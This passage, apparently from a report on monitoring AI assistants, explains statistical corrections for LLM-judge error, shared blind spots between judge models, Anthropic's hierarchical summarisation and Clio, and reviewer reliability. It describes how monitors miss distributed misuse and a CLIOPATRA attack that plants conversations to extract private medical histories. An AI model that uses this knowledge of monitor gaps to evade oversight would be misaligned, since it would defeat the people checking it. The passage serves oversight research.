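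Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the same number of human labels directly, assuming unlimited free labels from the judge. If recall and specificity are both 90%, the correction wins only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At 99%, the range widens to between about 1% and 99%. The correction therefore suits common faults, such as flattery or needless refusals, much better than rare violations. They also measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to win. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

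With this method, the human-labelled set doesn't need to contain violations at their natural rate. Staff can add known violations to measure recall, since a random sample would contain too few to measure it well. But the judge must have the same error rates on the labelled set as on real traffic. If staff fill the set with borderline cases, the judge will make more false alarms than usual, so its specificity will look too low and the corrected violation rate will be too low.

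### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, skips recall and specificity and measures the judge's overall bias instead. It takes four steps:

1. The judge labels a large random sample. It flags 2.0% of 100,000 exchanges.
2. People and the judge both label a separate, smaller random sample of 2,000. The judge flags 42 of them, or 2.1%, and people find 12 violations, or 0.6%.
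3. The provider subtracts the judge's rate on the small sample from the human rate. The difference is −1.5 percentage points.
4. It adds this difference to the judge's rate on the large sample, which gives 2.0% − 1.5% = 0.5%.

The standard error has one part for each sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for its square that can be written as

*j*(1 − *j*)/*N* + (*d* − *b*²)/*n*.

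Here *N* is the size of the large sample, *n* is the size of the small one, *d* is the share of the small sample on which people and the judge disagree, and *b* is the difference from step 3. Suppose the judge caught 11 of the 12 violations that people found and also flagged 31 harmless exchanges. Then *d* is 32 out of 2,000, or 1.6%, and the standard error is about 0.28 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.1%.

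Adding the judge's 100,000 labels made the estimate less precise than the one from the 2,000 human labels alone, which is 0.6% with a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. The judge's 31 false alarms add more noise than its 11 correct flags remove.

The usual remedy, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe, is to give the judge less weight:

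estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small one)

With λ = 1 this is the method above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones. Here it is about 0.26, which gives an estimate of 0.57% with a standard error of 0.15 points. The judge's 100,000 labels reduce the standard error about as much as 600 extra human labels would, which is a real but small saving for that many labels.

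Because people label a random sample, the estimate will on average match what they would have found by labelling everything, however bad the judge is. The judge may be biased against long answers or miss a whole category of harm, but its errors will appear in the small sample about as often as in the large one. The method doesn't correct for people's own mistakes or disagreements.

The guarantee holds only if the human sample is random. Suppose staff reuse 2,000 labels from the review queue, where people found violations in 46% of cases and the judge flagged 60%. Correcting by the difference of −14 points would give an estimated violation rate of −12%. A negative rate is easy to spot, but if reviewers merely skip long conversations, the estimate may be wrong and still look plausible. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats it as known that the method fails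 when cases for human labelling aren't chosen at random. The chances of selection can be unequal as long as they are known, since weights can correct for them.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased statistical method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This holds no matter how many exchanges the judge labels.

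The theorem applies when each answer is either good or bad, the human labels come from a uniform random sample, and the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives a good answer. If the model gives 5 bad answers in every 100, a judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 5 mistakes, which limits how many human labels it can save. In a favourable case, the judge catches all 5 bad answers and wrongly flags 5 good ones. Only half of its flags are right, so people still have to find out how many are false, and the saving in human labels is at most 47%. In an unfavourable case, the judge never flags anything, so it saves no human labels even though it agrees with people 95% of the time.

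When faults are rare, the theorem applies even to very accurate judges. In the earlier example, the judge agreed with people on 98.4% of exchanges, while 99.4% of exchanges contained no violation. To save more than half of the human labels, the judge would have to agree with people more than 99.4% of the time, so that it made fewer mistakes than there are violations. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the number of human labels can fall by at most a factor of 20.

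Their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers mostly showed savings well below half. The clear exception was when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. Larger savings are also possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a company has enough data to train a specialised judge. A judge could easily be accurate enough at checking whether an answer contains a phone number, but probably not at checking whether an assistant subtly encouraged a delusion.

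### Errors that models share

A provider might hope to replace the human labels with a second judge and trust whatever both judges agree on. This works only if the two make different mistakes. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the joint rate is

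*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.26, the joint rate rises to 2.2%, more than four times as high.

That correlation is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes on each model's activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But choosing a judge from another family hardly reduced their shared errors. With one kind of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each judge's accuracy mattered more than its family.

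Earlier studies found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

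Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

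Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine votes were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. This is the same calculation that shrinks a sample of ten exchanges from one conversation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%.

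The 100 people were themselves divided on some of these "errors", and the judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025. But Rao and Callison-Burch found much the same with newer models in September 2026. When Jev was wrong and most confident, other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Each vendor's more expensive model also repeated the errors. Shared errors also limit the cascades described earlier, because the second stage can only improve accuracy where it is right and the first stage is wrong. Cascades with the cheaper language models as the second stage beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

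Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that needs no human labels. A provider could ask two judges, in separate prompts, whether cocoa mulch is safe for dogs and whether it is poisonous to them. If both judges accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake on one of them. In the models' written verdicts, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. It missed the rest because the judges' answers were consistent. If both judges wrongly accept that the mulch is safe and also reject the claim that it is poisonous, the check finds no contradiction.

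Prediction-powered inference is still right on average when the judge and the assistant make the same error, because people will catch some cases in the random sample. But the mulch answer is probably too rare to appear among 2,000 exchanges. By the rule of three, a fault absent from that sample could still affect 0.15% of traffic.

### What the judge needs to see

Giving the judge better information may help more than choosing a better judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) tested the same judges with and without the material that an answer was supposed to respect, such as a retrieved web page. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't give a cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given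 the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, on a collection of claims that people had checked against source documents. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy of three judges |
|---|---|
| Without the source | 0.565 to 0.587 |
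| With the source | 0.775 to 0.795 |

The worst of the three judges did far better with the source than the best did without it, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. In another test, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. Telling the judge what requirements the answer had to meet reduced false alarms the most.

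A reference answer cannot safely replace the source. When the researchers gave the judge a correct reference summary alongside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. An article can have many good summaries, and the judge probably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer.

Kumar and colleagues tested 81 specific predictions against a standard they had set in advance, and only 32 met it. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. In several tests, a second model graded whether the judge had found the right error, and nobody checked those grades by hand. The results in the table are more reliable because they use existing human labels.

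A provider should therefore give the judge the conversation so far, the system prompt, the relevant policy and any pages or tool results that the assistant used. The mulch answer is harder to check because the assistant may have answered from memory, leaving no source. A program could look up a veterinary page and show it to the judge. This would also deal with the shared error, because the judge would no longer have to rely on the same false information as the assistant.

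### Keeping the correction up to date

A provider that publishes rates from a judge should have people label a new random subset in every reporting period. Two reviewers spending thirty seconds on each exchange could label 2,000 in a day. If they did this and the judge labelled another 100,000 every day, pooling a week's results would reduce the standard error in the earlier example from 0.15 percentage points to about 0.06.

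Pinterest also keeps a "Golden Set" of cases labelled by subject experts. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), the company uses it to compare models, improve their instructions and manage policy changes. Such a set is good for comparing two judges on the same difficult cases, but it can't replace the random subset because experts chose its cases.

The size of the subset matters too. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on 149 conversations from the public WildChat collection, so they didn't have to read private ones. That may be enough for common topics, but it would provide little information about rare violations. Among 149 harmless conversations, a judge with 98.5% specificity would wrongly flag about two, and a judge with 98.0% about three. That small difference in specificity is enough to change the estimated true rate from 0.56% to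 zero.

The provider should also correct the results separately by language and topic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased when a judge is more accurate on some parts of the data than on others. Suppose the judge's specificity is 98.5% overall but only 95.5% in Yoruba, and it flags 5% of Yoruba exchanges. Using the overall figure, the provider would conclude that 4% of Yoruba exchanges are violations. The true rate is about 0.6%, nearly the same as in the other languages. The provider might then impose stricter screening on Yoruba speakers because of the judge's errors.

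Reporting results separately for each group takes more human labels, but the groups don't all need the same number. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study is more efficient if people label more of the cases where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. For example, if a language makes up 10% of traffic and the judge errs on 16% of its exchanges, compared with 1% of exchanges in other languages, that language should get roughly 30% of the human labels.

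Finally, the provider has to measure the judge's errors again after each model change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared how well the same judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, using recall plus specificity minus one, where zero means the verdicts carry no information. One judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this number, small errors in it can have large effects. In one comparison, applying the judge's error rates on one model to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Kim, Garg and colleagues also recommend measuring each judge's errors separately for each model.

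If only the judge has changed, the new one can label the exchanges that people have already labelled, so nobody has to read anything new. If the assistant has changed, people have to label some of its new answers. Staff may also use the labelled exchanges to find the judge's mistakes and rewrite its instructions. They then need another random sample to measure the improvement, because the judge will probably do better on those exchanges than on the rest of the traffic.

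## Finding harmful patterns while limiting who reads conversations

A better screen or a larger sample of exchanges would still miss harm that is visible only across several exchanges. A user who tells Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks the same either way, and the fraud is visible only across thousands of them. Signs of distress can also build up gradually. A user might mention sleeping badly one week, look for a new home for her dog the next, and later ask about the dose of a common painkiller. A friend who saw all three messages might worry, even though each is ordinary.

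A program that connects such exchanges has to keep them for longer and gather more information about each person than a screening program does. Finding more patterns therefore tends to reduce users' privacy, even if no employee reads anything.

### Counting flags on an account

The simplest way to look for a pattern is to count an account's flags. Suppose a screen wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 1,000. A user who sends 1,000 harmless exchanges will get one flag on average, so a single flag means little. Ten flags would be strong evidence if the screen's errors were independent, because only about one such user in 9 million would get that many by chance. But the errors may not be independent, since a security engineer may ask about attacks all day and be wrongly flagged each time for the same reason.

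Counting also fails if the screen flags none of the clicks in a click farm. A classifier reduces each exchange to a score and discards the details that would connect one click to the next.

### Hierarchical summarisation

Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025), described its solution, which has four steps:

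1. A model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens. The original may contain hundreds of thousands, including screenshots. The summary covers what the user seemed to want and what happened in the outside world.
2. A model reads up to several hundred of these summaries, usually from one account, and writes a report on how the account uses Claude.
3. The model assigns a harm tier, using written definitions and examples. Staff use the tiers to decide which accounts to review.
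4. The report cites typical interactions, so that a reviewer can check its conclusions.

The reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to describe a violation, she reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations to support its conclusion. If an account is mostly a click farm, most of 20 random interactions should be clicks on advertisements, but if only 5% of its interactions are, she will find about one.

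The instructions also tell the model to flag obvious harm that the definitions don't cover. Under this instruction, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions didn't list.

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which runs the system, checked summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues gave no sample size, and the raters were checking their own employer's system. Still, this accuracy is good enough for finding a click farm, because if 12 of 300 summaries are inaccurate, the other 288 still show the pattern. The error rate matters more when a single interaction reveals what the user is doing.

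The quality of the account reports is harder to measure because they contain inferences about a user's overall behaviour, and checking one independently might mean reading hundreds of interactions. The team instead compared the harm tiers with reviewers' verdicts and used the results to improve the instructions. It found the reports "highly reliable" but published no precision or recall figures. Because the review covered only flagged cases, a harmful account with an innocent-looking report would not have counted as a miss.

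### Later evidence on patterns

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method independently in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave models harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and had other models monitor them. The monitors detected 77% of the tasks on average. Hierarchical summarisation improved detection by up to 13%, but the researchers still considered monitoring unreliable. Each task had at most 15 steps, so the test doesn't show how well the method works over weeks of use. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms.

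Anthropic says the method helps spot automated influence operations as well as cyber misuse. Anthropic (2025) also reported using the method with a system called Clio to investigate real cases of misuse.

Summaries can omit important details. *Magnet* (2026) studied users who build up a harmful capability through separate, innocent-looking sessions. Checking each session separately failed, and compressing the history along a single dimension worked badly because irrelevant material could crowd out the signal. The study recommends tracking what a user has become able to do instead of inferring intent. Anthropic's summaries record both intent and outcomes, which may help, but a model that summarises one interaction at a time can't predict which details will matter later.

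The account may also be the wrong unit to monitor, since one person can have several, including a new one opened after a ban. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and calls a language model when weak signals accumulate in a group. In simulated traffic, it caught coordinated cyber misuse about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay to 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, a discouraging result for a service that handles billions of messages a day.

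For distress, OpenAI uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can draw on when a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence seems to be emerging. They can change the assistant's answer without anyone reading the conversation. After OpenAI introduced the summaries and related training, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses in difficult tests that spanned several conversations rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates.

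In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more because a factual error in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

### Clio

Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, looks for patterns across many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described the method in *Clio* (2024). For each conversation, a model answers questions such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and groups nearby answers into clusters. Another model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and description. An analyst sees the descriptions and the size of each cluster, but not the conversations.

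One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and coordinated to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Clio can also reveal the screens' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with how concerning Claude rated them. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Claude's ratings can be wrong too, but staff can use such a gap to decide where to look for missed violations.

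To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated about 19,500 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right broad topic, although accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. To test privacy, the researchers had a model check 5,000 real conversations, and Clio's output from them at each stage, for identifying information. The model found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

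Part of this protection comes from dropping clusters with too few accounts or conversations, or merging them with others. This can hide small groups. Suppose 100 people have 5,000 conversations about a new kind of fraud in a week when the assistant has 500 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million will contain about ten of theirs. If a cluster needs at least 50, the fraud will be dropped from the results or merged into a cluster with a vaguer description. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

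For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace clusters back to accounts. Anthropic tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, so this must refer to Clio's other uses.

| | Hierarchical summarisation | Clio for research | Clio for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Usually one account, in depth | Many users | Many users |
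| Result | A report with a harm tier and citations | Cluster descriptions and sizes | Clusters with links to accounts |
| Small groups | Can find a single account | Drops or merges them | Keeps them, but may still miss rare cases |
| Who sees the result | Safeguards staff | Analysts and, since 2026, some outside researchers | A few authorised staff |

Clio's descriptions are also a poor guide to how common a harm is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that they tend to overstate problems, partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. A correct answer given without hedging may be classed as "overconfidence". If a researcher asks what went wrong in every conversation, Claude will find something wrong even in the good ones. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring rates.

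Privacy makes such errors harder to detect. In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic found that badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The researchers had first tried their questions on the public WildChat collection, but some that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. Labeling a small random sample by hand would reveal the problem, but someone would have to read those conversations.

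### Testing Clio's privacy

Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish. They identified no users, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered a stronger adversary who can plant conversations in the data. They ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats mixed with public ones. An adversary who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted histories were almost always correct. The attack succeeded less often in larger collections.

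Anthropic considers this attack possible but impractical, because the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling, automated checks and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that users' privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert perhaps millions of conversations, something malicious actors reportedly already do. The experiment shows that several imperfect filters in a row can all fail together, so the audit's good result is not a guarantee. It doesn't show that anyone's data has leaked from the real system.

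### Rules on human reading

Users have little choice about safety review. Anthropic tells them that its Trust and Safety team may read any conversation that the system flags. Settings that keep chats out of model training don't necessarily prevent such review. In 2025, OpenAI did not train on Temporary Chats but kept them for up to 30 days and could review them for abuse. Google's privacy notice for Gemini that year gave users more control over human review for product improvement. Reviewers, including outside contractors, read some chats for that purpose, but users could exclude future chats by turning off their activity history. Google still stored those chats for up to 72 hours.

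Companies can also separate a conversation from the user's identity. Google disconnected chats from accounts before reviewers saw them, and kept the reviewed copies for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals. Anthropic removes the user ID when its product and research teams read answers to its research interviews. This gives limited protection because the text itself may identify the user, as it did in about 10% of the conversations in Clio's privacy test. It is also unsuitable for enforcement, since a reviewer considering a ban needs to see the account's history.

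Enforcement therefore relies more on limiting access. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its hierarchical summaries as to the original conversations. This is sensible because a one-page summary of months of someone's life is much easier to misuse than thousands of pages of chat.

Short retention protects users but makes slow patterns harder to find. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, it can't see distress that builds over three months. As a compromise, OpenAI keeps only the safety summaries, for a limited time. Anthropic, by contrast, extended retention to five years in 2025 for users who did not opt out of model training, according to Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. It revised its privacy policy again in July 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

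Apple took a stricter approach with Private Cloud Compute, the server system it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and to prevent even its own administrators from reading the contents. Outside researchers can inspect the software to check these claims. A provider using this design can still screen a request while processing it, but can't review an account's history or sample past conversations. It has to rely on testing before release, reports from users and public collections such as WildChat.

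### The dispute over automated reading

Tamkin and colleagues argue that Clio lets a company learn about misuse without having people read millions of conversations. An employee who reads a confession might recognise the user or repeat it to a friend, but a program that counts topics and discards the text will do neither. Automation also spares staff from reading distressing material all day.

The main objection is that automation makes it cheap to watch everyone. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Reading them would take 100 reviewers at least a full working day. At Clio's 2024 price, a billion conversations would cost less than $500,000, which many governments could afford. There is demand for such tools, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude to build systems that identify and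 monitor dissidents. A provider that can search every conversation for signs of fraud could also search for signs of political opposition, if its owners wanted to or a government forced it to.

This objection is strongest against systems that link results to individuals. A report on one account could endanger its owner even if no employee ever opened the report, whereas a cluster of a million people looking for jobs exposes nobody. So besides keeping people from reading conversations, a provider needs to limit what its software may look for and which results it stores under a user's name.

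Human review sometimes protects the user. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on Clio clusters alone, because a cluster may include people who have done nothing wrong. If the software wrongly groups someone with spammers, having an authorised reviewer read a few of their conversations probably harms them less than losing the account would.

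## How accurately human reviewers judge

Reading a few conversations protects a user from a wrongful ban only if the reviewer judges them correctly. In the worked example, 93 reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the 10,000 false flags that reached them. If they also dismissed 10% of the 8,550 true flags, they would miss 855 violations a day, compared with the 1,000 that the screen missed. A provider therefore needs to measure the error rates of both its reviewers and its software.

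### What a reviewer works with

OpenAI says its reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information. When staff investigate a serious case further, they rate its overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

Reviewers apply a written policy and mostly see cases that someone has decided to look for. When ChatGPT began affirming users' delusions, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so even reviewers who judged every case correctly would have missed most of the users in crisis.

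User reports don't reliably fill that gap. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers from two conversations about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one report got a response. Someone at OpenAI may have read the others, but the researchers had no way of knowing.

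Other reviewers read chats to improve the product rather than to enforce rules. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) uses leaked documents to describe how people read real ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) adds that these contractors may see memory summaries, which are notes about the user from earlier chats, even after OpenAI removes the username. These notes can help a reviewer judge whether an answer suited the user, but they also make the user easier to recognise.

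Time limits vary with the work. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli quotes a newspaper report on contractors who rate and moderate the output of Google's AI products. One of them had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with at most ten minutes for each. That is about four times the 2.4 minutes in the worked example, but it may still be too little time to check a medical answer.

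### A small team with a long queue

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Users send billions of messages a day, so the group presumably sees only what remains after heavy automatic filtering. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen its review processes and escalation criteria.

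A correct verdict can come too late to be useful. If 50,000 cases are waiting and a team reads 10,000 a day in order of arrival, a case about a suicide plan that arrives on Monday will wait until Saturday. Supervisors can shorten the queue by allowing less time for each case, but reviewers will probably make more mistakes. A provider should measure what share of urgent cases its reviewers reach in time, as well as how often they are right.

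### Why 98% agreement can be weak

The usual check on reviewers is to have two of them judge the same cases separately. Suppose reviewers A and B each read the same 1,000 exchanges, few of which break a rule.

| | B: violation | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A: harmless | 10 | 975 | 985 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 980 of 1,000 exchanges, or 98%. But of the 25 exchanges that at least one of them calls a violation, they agree on only five. Nearly all of their agreement is on obviously harmless exchanges.

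Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Each reviewer calls 1.5% of the exchanges violations. If they did so at random, they would both say "violation" with probability 0.015² and both say "harmless" with probability 0.985². The sum of these, *e*, is about 0.9705. Kappa is then (0.9800 − 0.9705) / (1 − 0.9705), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

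Kappa also depends on how common violations are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges, and their errors are independent. On traffic with 1% violations, they agree 98% of the time and their kappa is 0.35. On a set where half the exchanges are violations, they agree 83% of the time, but their kappa is 0.65. The reviewers are equally good in both cases, so a lower kappa on one queue doesn't show that its staff are worse than those on another.

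Agreement rates are more informative when reported separately for each verdict. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people agreed with an automated judge on about 98% of the answers it had called safe, but relabelled 11% of those it had called unsafe. If the judge had called only one answer in 100 unsafe, overall agreement would still be about 98%, which would hide the higher rate of disagreement about the unsafe ones.

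None of these figures measures accuracy. Two reviewers who both believe that cocoa mulch is safe for dogs will agree perfectly and be wrong.

### Disagreement about what is safe

Safety datasets usually include ratings from three to five people per conversation, too few to show how opinion divides. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States, from several ethnic and age groups, rate the same 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 raters whose work was poor, such as those who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, leaving 104 raters for every conversation.

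So many ratings make it possible to calculate how often a small panel would reach a different verdict from the whole group. If 40% of the group considers an answer unsafe, a random panel of three will call it unsafe by majority vote 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32% of the time. Two careful panels can therefore easily reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

Which group of raters agrees most depends on how agreement is measured. Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among Latine raters when they used a measure of inter-rater reliability, but among white raters when they used the share who chose the most popular answer. A review team's make-up can also change its verdicts. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher harm ratings than men, and this was not because the images depicted women.

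Expert training doesn't remove differences between reviewers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same instructions and scored each answer on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the answers rather than the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 usually considered the minimum acceptable.

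The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Much of the disagreement was systematic, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that the raters differed in approach, with one approach putting safety first, another giving more weight to keeping the person engaged, and a third drawing on the person's culture. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 1 for failing to send the user to a crisis line and another gives it 5 for keeping the user talking, the average of 3 represents neither view.

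Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much the profession disagrees, and they judged only short texts. But psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of a standard diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about teenagers' mental health, also found it difficult to get clinicians to agree on the right balance of safety approaches. The clinicians who checked answers for OpenAI in 2025 agreed 71 to 77% of the time, which would mean a kappa of only about 0.4 to 0.5 if half the answers were desirable.

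More training can correct a reviewer who has misread the policy. When two reviewers understand the policy and still disagree about how directive an assistant should be with a suicidal user, the company has to choose an approach and write it down. Otherwise, how a user is treated depends on which reviewer opens the case.

### People miss what they rarely see

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans and medical images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also showed it.

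People miss rare targets partly because those who rarely find anything demand more evidence before reporting a target, and partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 participants search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

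Rarity can also lead people to identify too many cases. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people faces, some of them threatening. As threatening faces became less common, people began to call neutral ones threatening. Feedback is one likely reason why rarity leads to missed cases in some studies and false alarms in others. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examined its influence in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. A reviewer who sees few violations might therefore miss a hidden one and also flag a tasteless joke that she would have passed when violations were more common.

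Most of these experiments used pictures, so the miss rates may not carry over to text. Searching a long conversation for one dangerous sentence is probably similar to the picture tasks, but deciding whether a single short message is a threat resembles them less.

In the worked example, 46% of the cases that reach reviewers are violations, so the rare-target effect should be weak. It should be much stronger in random audits, where nearly everything is harmless. When reviewers found 12 violations in a random sample of 2,000 exchanges, the provider took 0.6% as the violation rate based on human review. If the reviewers missed 30% of the violations, the sample contained about 17, and the rate was nearly 0.9%. Prediction-powered inference can't correct for violations that the reviewers missed.

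### Following the machine's suggestion

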